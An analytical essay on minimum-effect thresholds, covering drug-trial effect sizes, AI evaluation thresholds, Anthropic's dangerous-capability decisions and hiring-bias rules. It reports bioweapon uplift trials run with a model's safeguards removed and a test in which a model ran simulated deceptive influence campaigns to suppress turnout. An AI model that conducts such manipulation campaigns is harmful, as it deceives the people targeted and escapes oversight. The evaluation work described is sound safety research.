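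This argument seems to us to refute the 7-point cut-off, but it does not refute NICE's cut-off of 3 points, which would require an average of about 11. Hieronymus and colleagues admit that they have no better cut-off to offer, but argue that the Hamilton total is a poor measure, partly because it counts the drugs' side effects, such as sexual and stomach problems, as symptoms of depression. In one pooled analysis, the drugs' effect was 0.27 standard deviations on the total score but 0.40 on depressed mood alone.

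### Lecanemab and a difference of 0.45 points

Lecanemab is an antibody that removes a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 1,795 participants, which measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes, a scale from 0 to 18. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on average, and patients on a placebo by 1.66. The difference of 0.45 points had a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.67 and a p-value below 0.001.

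Some doctors thought this effect was too small for patients to notice. The trial enrolled people with mild dementia and people with mild cognitive impairment, an early stage before dementia. Muir and colleagues reviewed studies that suggest several thresholds for mild cognitive impairment alone.

| How researchers set the threshold for mild cognitive impairment | Decline that counts as important |
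|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation, in a clinical trial | 0.39 points |
| Clinicians' overall impression of minimal decline | 0.64 points |
| Clinicians' record of a meaningful decline | 0.98 points |
| One step down on another dementia scale | 1.08 points |
| Half a standard deviation, in a large research database | 1.12 points |

Lecanemab's effect is above the first number and below the rest. The two thresholds based on half a standard deviation differ by a factor of almost three, probably because the patients in the trial were more alike than those in the database. A company that could choose between these thresholds could decide whether its drug's effect met the minimum.

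Muir and colleagues choose a minimum effect of 1 point for mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for mild dementia. The second number has the same problem as the 7-point threshold for antidepressants. Patients on the placebo declined by only 1.66 points on average, so a drug that stopped the disease completely would have had an effect of 1.66 points, less than the required 2.

*Treatments for Alzheimer's and the declaration of Helsinki* (2025) makes a weaker argument, that the effect is clinically meaningless because 0.45 is smaller than 0.5, the smallest step on the scale. But an average can be smaller than any single step. If 45 patients in 100 each ended up 1 point better and the rest did not change, the average benefit would be 0.45.

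Defenders of the drug point to what a step on the scale means in daily life. Tarawneh and Pankratz (2024) note in *The search for clarity regarding "clinically meaningful outcomes" in Alzheimer disease* that half a point on the memory part of the scale can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with everyday activities. They conclude that many treated patients probably benefited noticeably and others did not. They also accept that nobody has established a threshold for a meaningful difference between groups, and that the true average effect could be too small to matter.

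How large the effect sounds also depends on how it is expressed. Supporters describe it as a 27% slowing of decline, which is the 0.45-point difference divided by the placebo group's decline of 1.66 points. *Treatments for Alzheimer's and the declaration of Helsinki* argues for about 9%, which is the same difference divided by the placebo group's final score of roughly 4.9. Others say the drug delayed decline by 6.6 months, because the placebo group took 11.4 months to decline by 1.21 points and the lecanemab group took 18.

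*How should the results of Alzheimer's disease treatment trials be communicated* (Hazan, Salemme and colleagues, 2026) warns that families may take this estimate to mean six more months of driving or living independently, though the trial measured neither. The estimate also depends on how fast the comparison group declines. For patients who had taken the drug for three years, researchers calculated that it saved 6.8 months compared with one outside group and 8.9 months compared with another.

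A benefit also has to be weighed against the treatment's burdens and risks. Lecanemab requires an infusion every two weeks, and scans showed brain swelling or fluid in 12.6% of treated patients, compared with 1.7% on the placebo, although most cases caused no symptoms. A patient might reasonably take a harmless pill for a 0.45-point benefit but decline lecanemab for the same benefit, so there may be no single minimum for the scale.

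### One patient's change and the difference between averages

Both disputes involve comparing an average difference between groups with a threshold for change in one person. *Minimal important change (MIC)*, a review of how researchers use these thresholds, assumes that each patient has a personal limit for an important change over time. It defines the threshold as the average of those limits, but no patient experiences the difference between two group averages. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. According to *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* (2025), some researchers use "minimal important difference" only for groups, while others also use it for individuals.

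Suppose two drugs each beat a placebo by an average of 2 points on the Hamilton scale. One gives every patient 2 extra points of improvement. The other gives a quarter of patients 8 extra points and does nothing for the rest. Both drugs would fail a rule that requires an average difference of 3 points, even though the second helps a quarter of patients by more than the 7-point threshold.

Muir and colleagues therefore want trials to report how many patients in each group cross a threshold. In a trial of donanemab, a drug similar to lecanemab, about 37% of patients on a placebo and 25% on the drug moved to a worse stage of dementia within 18 months. Doctors would have to treat about eight patients to prevent one such decline, a result that is easier to picture than a difference of a fraction of a point.

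Counting the patients who pass a threshold can mislead in the other direction, by making a small benefit look large. Suppose improvement in the antidepressant trials followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and every patient on a drug gained exactly 1.8 points more than they would have on a placebo. About 63% of patients on the drug and 54% on the placebo would then improve by at least 7 points. Researchers could report that the drug helped 9 more patients in every 100 to reach a noticeable improvement, even though everyone got the same small benefit and some were just close enough to the threshold for it to lift them over. Hazan and colleagues raise this objection and add that the result changes with the threshold, especially if researchers choose it afterwards. The safest approach is to publish the average difference together with the share of patients above several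 thresholds.

These disputes have not produced an agreed number, but researchers can rule some numbers out. A threshold is too high to be a minimum if only a near-perfect treatment could meet it, and a threshold that depends on how varied the patients are does not measure importance. That leaves a range, and picking one number from it is partly a convention.

### Cohen's small, medium and large

Psychologists often skip this work and rely on the usual labels for Cohen's d, which call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The statistician Jacob Cohen compared a small effect to the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, which is about the same size, and a medium effect to the difference between 14- and 18-year-old girls. He warned that the meaning of the labels depends on the field of research, and recommended them only when researchers had no better basis. Cook and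 colleagues also consider them a last resort for planning a trial.

For failure rates, the label can also depend on the calculation. The 50-prompt comparison had a Cohen's d of 0.35, between small and medium. But Cook and colleagues also list odds ratios that correspond roughly to Cohen's labels: 1.44 for small, 2.48 for medium and 4.27 for large. The old model gave 2 harmful replies and 48 harmless ones, and the new model gave 7 and 43. The odds ratio is therefore

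$$\frac{7/43}{2/48} \approx 3.9$$

which is close to large. The two methods disagree because the odds-ratio conversion treats "harmful" as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale, and a rare result then corresponds to the far end of that scale. A developer could choose whichever label it preferred.

Software for testing AI models has adopted the labels anyway. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents a tool for evaluations with up to millions of examples. The tool reports Cohen's d to help users judge whether a difference matters in practice, and the paper explains d with the conventional labels, such as "small" for 0.2. These labels aren't based on any consequence for the people who use the model. A d of 0.2 could describe a change in spelling mistakes or in wrong drug doses, and the label would be "small" in both cases.

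In 2021, Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens showed how psychologists could use an anchor instead. Participants twice filled in a questionnaire about their positive and negative feelings, then said whether they felt different from the first time. The average change in score among people who felt slightly different is an estimate of the smallest change that people notice. This method suits research on mood, but many important effects are impossible to feel, such as a lower risk of a heart attack from taking aspirin.

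### What could anchor a threshold for AI

The closest equivalent of Jaeschke's method would be to ask users whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. Users can judge slow replies and needless refusals well, but not rare harms. If the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, someone who has 100 relevant conversations will see an average of 1.3 failures instead of 1 and can't notice the change, even though it means many more failures across millions of users. Users may also enjoy harmful replies, such as flattery, and people harmed by someone else's use of a model aren't asked.

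Experts can recognize harms that users miss, and their judgment has the firmest basis in medicine. In their primer on language models in healthcare, McKinney and colleagues recommend using enough test cases to detect a clinically important difference. They describe a hospital where physicians reviewed discharge summaries written by AI and recorded each error's type, how severe the harm could be and how likely that harm was. A developer could use such ratings to set a limit on serious errors rather than on all errors.

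McKinney and colleagues also recommend decision curve analysis, which measures a model by the treatment decisions it leads to. Suppose doctors would treat a patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, if its probability were at least 10%. This threshold implies that they consider a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The model's net benefit is then the number of cases it catches minus a ninth of its false alarms.

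| Results in 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 40 | 42 |
| False alarms | 90 | 135 |
| Net benefit | 30 | 27 |

Model B catches more cases but is worse overall, by the equivalent of 3 missed cases per 1,000 patients. It is much easier for a hospital to discuss whether that difference matters than whether a difference in accuracy or a Cohen's d matters. But McKinney and colleagues write that even in healthcare, researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures.

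Incident records could connect test scores with real harm. Suppose a company found that its models caused about 20 confirmed incidents a month when they failed 1% of a test and about 40 when they failed 2%. A rise of 0.5 percentage points in the failure rate would then mean roughly 10 more incidents a month, and people could debate that number. To establish this relationship, the company would need records from many models and would have to keep the test and the number of users fairly constant, or adjust for changes. Many harms also go unreported. If users report only one incident in ten, the company will underestimate the harm of each extra point tenfold.

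Developers already have an anchor in the product that a model replaces, and they could copy the FDA's two steps. Suppose a company wants to replace a safety filter with a cheaper one. In earlier tests, the old filter cut the rate of harmful replies from 3.0% to 1.0%, a reduction of 2.0 points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 2.4. The company would take the cautious estimate of 1.6 points and halve it to get a margin of 0.8 points. It would then have to show that the rate with the new filter is below 1.8% if the rate with the old one is still 1.0%.

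That example also shows that the method can be lenient, because a new filter could pass while letting through well over 50% more harmful replies than the old one. The company could instead require the new filter to keep 90% of the cautious estimate, which would lower the margin to 0.16 points. It would also have to test the old filter again, because attackers may have learned to get around it since the original tests. If the old filter was unacceptable, showing that the new one is nearly as good doesn't make the new one acceptable.

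For common harms, a developer could combine these anchors by starting from the product being replaced, asking experts and affected users before the test what increase would be unacceptable, and later correcting the number with incident records. If the anchors give different thresholds, as they did for lecanemab, the developer should publish the range and say whether its decision would change depending on which value in the range it used. A catastrophe that has never happened has no incident records or affected users, so the threshold has to come almost entirely from expert judgment about what someone could do with a model that reaches a given test score.

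## Minimum-effect thresholds in tests of dangerous capabilities

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published numerical limits for several tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters say that setting limits in advance stops a developer from explaining away an unwelcome result. Skeptics answer that the developer chooses the limits and interprets the results, and can change both later. Anthropic's system cards from May 2025 to September 2026 contain some evidence for each side.

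### Rule-out and rule-in thresholds

Anthropic sorts its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model scores below the threshold, the company concludes that the capability is absent, but a higher score means only that the test can't rule it out. A rule-in test is meant to show that the capability is present, so its tasks are harder and its threshold is higher. Rule-in tests usually involve uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

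Some tests have one threshold for ruling a capability out and a higher one for ruling it in. In two such tests, the model had to plan the steps for acquiring a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would rule out the capability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between would call for more testing. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one test and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 55% and 63.5%.

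A rule-out test works like a non-inferiority test, and a rule-in test works like a minimum-effect test. But Anthropic mostly compares the score itself with the threshold, without checking whether the whole confidence interval is on one side of it.

If Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, the company would release the model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. These include filters that block dangerous biology questions and stronger security against theft of the model.

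### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

Anthropic defined uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average without it. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while one of 5 or more would add significant risk.

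| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

So the result for Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, and a developer that applied the threshold mechanically would have released the model without the extra protections. Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the dangerous capability, so it released Opus 4 under Level 3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had the capability.

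Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's experts questioned the model over three days and saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process. But every participant in the trial made at least one critical error. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on only 17, well below the threshold of 27.

### How uncertain the uplift was

Anthropic does not define "±" where it reports the trial. Elsewhere in the card, it describes a difference between two figures with ± signs as "well within the margin of error", which suggests a 95% margin. In the trial, though, the symbol could instead mean a standard error or the standard deviation of individual scores.

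An approximate 95% interval for the uplift under each reading comes from a standard formula for ratios, which works on the logarithm of the ratio because ratios have a longer tail upward than downward:

$$2.53 \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{SE_{\text{model}}}{63}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{SE_{\text{control}}}{25}\right)^2}\right)$$

| What "± 13%" means | Standard error of each average | 95% interval for the uplift |
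|---|---|---|
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 |
| Standard deviation, with about nine people per group | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 |

All three intervals include 2.8, so whichever reading is right, the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable. The formula is imprecise when the control group's score is this uncertain. Fieller's method, which handles this uncertainty better, gives 1.6 to 5.4 for the first reading and 1.8 to 3.9 for the third. It gives no upper limit for the second, because the control group's true average could be close to zero.

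Anthropic's caution therefore seems right to us. If we assume beforehand that every ratio is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true uplift was above 2.8 is between 29% and 43%, depending on the reading. By the rule for weighing expected losses, a developer should add the safeguards if wrongly leaving them out would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly adding them. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, wrongly leaving them out would be far more than 2.4 times as bad.

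Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the extra protections, and readers need to know what "±" means to tell whether the trial supports treating the two models differently. If it is a 95% margin, the interval for Sonnet 4 runs from 0.9 to 3.0, which also includes 2.8. If it is a standard deviation, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.5, and the trial does distinguish the two models. Anthropic had another reason to treat them differently, since Deloitte's experts rated Sonnet 4 about the same as the previous model. But it also acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

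Anthropic would have needed a much larger trial to show that Opus 4's uplift was below the threshold of 2.8. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and the true uplift is 2.53, a trial would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing this, with a 5% risk of error. With groups of 8 to 10, small chance differences in the control group can change the result. If the people without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.9, which is over the threshold.

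### A threshold that no score could reach

The upper threshold, an uplift of 5, may have been impossible for any model to reach in this trial. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic does not say that scores can exceed 100%.

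Anthropic gives an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, but doesn't define it. If raw uplift means the simple difference between the two averages, people with the model would have had to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the difference divided by the score with the model. In that case 0.8 is the same as an uplift of 5, since

$$\frac{U - C}{U} = 0.8 \quad\text{means}\quad U = 5C$$

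where $U$ is the score with the model and $C$ the score without it. On either definition, a perfect score of 100% would have counted as inconclusive. The trial could rule the danger out but could never rule it in.

This is a general weakness of thresholds stated as ratios. If the control group scores 10%, the largest possible uplift is 10, and if it scores 50%, the largest is 2. A test with an easier task or better-educated participants therefore tends to show less uplift, whatever the model can do. Developers can avoid the problem by running the control group first, or by stating the threshold as a score that people with the model must not exceed. A score is also easier for readers to picture. With a control average of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 is a score of 70%.

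### Near misses for Claude Opus 4.5

Six months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under the same Level 3 protections. The company first had to decide whether the model had reached either of two higher capability levels: being able to substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, or being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Three results were very close to their thresholds.

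| Test | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' plans for reconstructing a virus | 1.97 times the control group's score | More than 2 |
| AI research tasks | 0.604 | 0.6 |
| Hard software problems | 21 of 45 (47%) | More than 50% |

The first result came from a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise had to write a laboratory protocol for a virus that is hard to reconstruct. Anthropic had registered two warning signs in advance. One was an uplift above 2, meaning that people with the model averaged more than twice the control group's score. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors per protocol, out of a possible 18. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8% and made 5.8 critical errors. Their uplift was 1.97, which implies that the control group averaged about 33.9%. If the control group had averaged 33.3%, the uplift would have been above 2.

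No feasible trial could distinguish 1.97 from 2. If scores vary from person to person by 13 points, as in the third reading of the Opus 4 trial, doing so would take about 5,000 experts per group. The conditions of the trial also affected the result. Participants had four days, twice as long as in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic notes that the control group scored higher than before, which makes a ratio of 2 harder to reach.

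Anthropic did not treat 1.97 as decisive. It decided that Opus 4.5 was below the higher level mainly because the experts' plans still contained errors that would have made them fail, and because outside specialists saw some added risk but not enough to require more protection. It also wrote that the conclusion was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had a limited understanding of state weapons programs.

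On the AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 was just over the limit, so the test could no longer rule out the higher level. The model had also passed most of the thresholds in a second set of research tasks. Anthropic then considered a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could completely replace an entry-level researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the higher level, adding that it had only just reached the benchmark thresholds.

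To rule out the capability, the survey required that fewer than half of the respondents believe the model could replace a junior researcher and that their median estimate of its productivity boost be below 3 times. The median was 2 times (a 100% improvement), so the survey ruled the capability out. The mean was 3.2 times (a 220% improvement), which would have exceeded the limit if Anthropic had applied it to the mean. The median is a reasonable choice because one enthusiastic respondent can't move it much, but Anthropic describes the survey as new and its thresholds as likely to change.

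Much less depended on the software problems, which measured progress toward a lower level. Anthropic aimed to have certain security protections in place by the time a model reached that level, and Opus 4.5 already had them. Solving 23 of the 45 problems would have put the model over the limit. If we treat the problems as a sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from 33% to 61%, so we cannot tell from this test whether it would solve most problems of this kind.

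In these decisions, the thresholds made Anthropic look harder at the evidence and publish results that it might otherwise have described only as "improved", but they did not determine what it did. Anthropic says that reaching a threshold in a single test never automatically means that a model has reached a capability level. The chief executive and the official responsible for the safety policy decide after considering all the evidence. That is sensible when each test is weak, but it means that outsiders can't predict from the thresholds what the company will do.

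For AI research, Anthropic avoided the problem by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, as if each had reached the higher level. A developer that takes the precaution either way doesn't have to argue about whether 0.604 is really above 0.6. This works only when the burden of the precaution is small enough to accept for models that turn out not to need it.

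### From numbers to descriptions

By 2026, Anthropic's models were exceeding most of its numerical limits, and the company came to rely more on verbal descriptions of dangerous capabilities. For example, the 80% line on the virus-acquisition tasks was a "rule-in threshold" in 2025, but in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic calls it a benchmark of "notable capability". Opus 4.8 scored 77% and 89% on the two tasks.

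Anthropic also rewrote the description of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered a model that could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With such a model, a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work.

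Anthropic says this clarifies what it had always meant. A newsletter review of the card, also titled *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the change a weakening because the new threshold is "strictly harder" for a model to reach. The review adds that the policy document itself calls it a revision.

The critic is right that the new wording requires more help from the model. A model could save an expert team months of work, which is surely significant help, without replacing a world-class specialist. But "strictly" goes too far, because the required damage went down. The old wording covered only catastrophes far beyond COVID-19, while a footnote to the new wording includes events comparable to COVID-19. Current models probably stay below the threshold because they don't give enough help, so we think the change made the threshold harder to reach in practice.

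Anthropic's defense doesn't answer the objection. Anthropic writes that its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That would be true whether the threshold's meaning had stayed the same or the threshold had been raised. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would have to argue that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

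The change made little difference to the decision about Opus 4.8, because Anthropic judged that model by comparison with a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below the threshold under the old wording. The change matters more for later models. A developer that changes a threshold should judge at least the next frontier model against both versions, so that readers can see whether the new wording changed the result.

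The threshold for automated AI research also changed. In November 2025, a model had to be able to replace an entry-level remote researcher. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, it had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and did not find one. It no longer ran the automated research tests, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

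### Judging a model against a description

In September 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace a rare specialist, which is the test for the new weapons threshold. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

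The lack of a clear difference doesn't show that the model had replaced the specialists, because five teams are too few to show much either way. If there were no real difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, so even the clearest possible win for them would have had a p-value of 0.10.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold mainly because of what experts saw when they tried to use it for weapons planning. The model rarely had original ideas, its plans were overly optimistic, and it made errors that only an expert would catch. Biologists rated the help they got from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and their median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

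These observations tell us more about the danger than a multiple-choice score does, but nobody said in advance how many original ideas or undetected errors would have changed the verdict. Numerical limits can be arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether a model exceeded them, whereas with a verbal threshold they mostly have to trust the developer's interpretation of its own experts' findings.

A developer could combine the two by registering a rule for the experts' ratings. For example, it could commit to treating a model as over the threshold if two experts each gave a rating of 4. Anthropic already applied some extra caution without such a rule. It gave Mythos 5.1 broader biology safeguards than it gave weaker models, although it had placed all these models below the threshold.

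### The "inconclusive" manipulation result

In the same card, Anthropic reports a numerical result in the dangerous range. Anthropic had defined two tiers for the risk that a model manipulates people. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

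Anthropic tested this on simulated social media, using a version of Mythos 5.1 without most of its safety training. The model ran one campaign to depress turnout for a candidate and another to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The previous model in the series, Mythos 5, had scored 24.0 and 23.5.

The new scores were in the range that Anthropic associated with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model was near the top of what the test could measure, so the test no longer distinguished between capability levels around the threshold. Also, Claude simulated the campaigns' targets, while Tier 2 depends partly on how real people respond.

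The first reason is weaker than the second, because a near-perfect score is hardly a reason to think that the model falls short. The second is a good one, because a simulated user's trust in the model is weak evidence of whether a person would trust it. But Anthropic knew before the test that the users would be simulated. If no score could have shown that a model had reached Tier 2, the company should have said so when it set the range.

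The burden of proof had also shifted. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it acted as if the model might be. In September 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5.1 had not "conclusively surpassed" Tier 2, so it was now assuming safety until the evidence proved danger. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 even though the model's uplift was in the acceptable range, and it did not conclude that Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2 even though the model's scores were in that tier's range. A threshold set in advance constrains a decision only if the developer also says in advance how it will treat an unclear result.

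### Other developers and the EU code

Developers describe the main danger in biology in similar terms. Ho and Berg compared the frameworks in June 2025 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a level for meaningful help to people with limited resources and some scientific training. But they found no clear thresholds for individual tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and no published biological risk results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Readers could therefore rarely tell how one company's model would do on another's test.

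The companies have also responded to unclear evidence in somewhat similar ways. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached its "High" level in biology as a precaution, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it has the dangerous capability, so that the company has time to respond. In August 2025, xAI set a different kind of limit, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limit is easy to check, but it measures how often the safeguards fail rather than what a person could do with the answers.

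The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a more formal procedure. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers to define measurable tiers of model capability for each serious risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, developers can use other criteria and explain why.

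The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This margin is a buffer, unlike the margin in a statistical test, so that developers act before a measured result reaches the limit. It must allow for errors in the tests, safeguards that fail and improvements in the model after testing. Developers choose its size, and the code requires only that it be appropriate to the risk.

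A 20% safety margin would lower the uplift limit of 2.8 to 2.24. Opus 4, at 2.53, would have exceeded that limit, with no need to argue about what "close" means. The pre-registered limit of 2 for Opus 4.5 would have dropped to 1.6, well below the observed 1.97. A developer that already considers its limit conservative, as Anthropic did in that trial, might see a further margin as excessive. It could instead publish one limit for the capability it believes is dangerous and a lower one at which it will act, so that readers can see how cautious the lower limit is.

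Alternatively, a developer could base the buffer on the data by acting whenever the upper end of the confidence interval passes the limit. Unlike a fixed percentage, this rewards developers for running larger trials. But a developer would still need extra room for differences between the test and a real attack.

Anthropic says that its manipulation tiers are part of the framework it uses to comply with the code and with a similar law in California. A score in the Tier 2 range, from a test with known limitations, seems to be the kind of case a safety margin is meant for. The tiers are only partly measurable. Researchers can estimate whether a campaign needs less than 10% human oversight, but showing that people's beliefs changed over the long term without their noticing would take experiments on people, which raise ethical problems.

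### Do the scores track real danger?

All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that a higher test score means a more dangerous model. Ho and Berg doubt that the tests reliably show how dangerous a model is. Models quickly reached or passed expert level on most public biology benchmarks, but nobody knows how much closer that brings an amateur to making a weapon. In their view, a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. That supports using such tests to rule out danger, with little support for using them to confirm it.

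Ho and Berg also note that developers use "saturated" loosely. Anthropic called a virology test saturated because its models had passed the experts' average of 22.1%, but the highest score they could find from any model was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Such a test can still separate stronger models from weaker ones even though its threshold is no longer useful. Scores on the manipulation test were much closer to the maximum, at nearly 30 out of 32.

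Skeptics of the danger from language models also object that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory and manual skills that people learn by practice. Written tests hardly address either objection. Ho and Berg take both seriously but don't find them decisive, because experts don't agree that manual skill is the main obstacle and many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that existing tests are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests had not ruled out the danger.

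Their position makes sense if the developer has to prove safety, but not if the critic has to prove danger. One drawback is that a developer with poor tests could end up restricting all its models indefinitely, even for biologists who would benefit from using them. Another is that companies have a reason to test less thoroughly or report less. Ho and Berg suggest putting more trust in outside evaluators such as government institutes, although those evaluators may not get access to a model before its release.

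Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accepts that written trials are "imperfect proxies" for a real attack. In 2024, the company ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic tasks, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that manual skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. The trial cannot rule out that the model helped, because eight people are too few and, if the tasks were easy enough for everyone, the model had little room to improve the results.

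A larger laboratory trial doesn't automatically validate thresholds based on written plans. The Active Site trial's upper bound of 2.62 for uplift isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's limit of 2.8, because the trial measured success at laboratory tasks, while Anthropic's figure compares scores for written plans. A rubric can give a plan 63% even if one critical error would make it fail in practice, so the two ratios can differ greatly for the same model.

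Researchers could test whether people who write better plans also do better in the laboratory by having the same people write a plan and then attempt harmless work that needs similar skills. If people with better plans were no more successful, an uplift threshold for plans would have little to do with danger, however carefully the developer had set it. If they were more successful, the results would show roughly how many more people succeed for each extra 10 points on the plan. Developers could then decide how large an increase in success is unacceptable, set the threshold to match, and defend it with firmer evidence than a threat analysis that outsiders can't inspect.

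## Size rules and significance rules in hiring-bias audits

AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, but US employers have had a federal one since 1978. Judges, regulators and psychologists still disagree about whether a hiring gap must be large, unlikely to be due to chance, or both to count as evidence of discrimination.

American law can hold employers responsible for discrimination they did not intend, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers job requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes that Congress later wrote disparate impact into the statute. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff first shows that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the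 practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Size and significance rules apply at the first step, so an employer that fails one has to justify its practice but has not yet lost.

### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. The guidelines compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects:

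$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If the ratio is below four fifths (0.8), the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a disparity that the employer has to justify. In an example from HR-Guide's *EEO*, 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants pass a test. The ratio is 0.6, so the test fails the rule.

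The guidelines make exceptions in both directions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference can count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. So the agencies first judge by the size of the difference, but may revise that judgment based on how certain the difference is. The guidelines do not define practical significance.

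The agencies explained the small-numbers exception in a question-and-answer document, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. In one example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%. The agencies would generally not act on a result that one different hire could reverse.

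### Two or three standard deviations

The Supreme Court used a test of certainty in two cases in 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* was about grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Of the 870 people called for jury service over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American. To judge such a result, one compares the number expected from a random draw with the number observed, and divides the gap by the standard deviation:

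$$\frac{np - x}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

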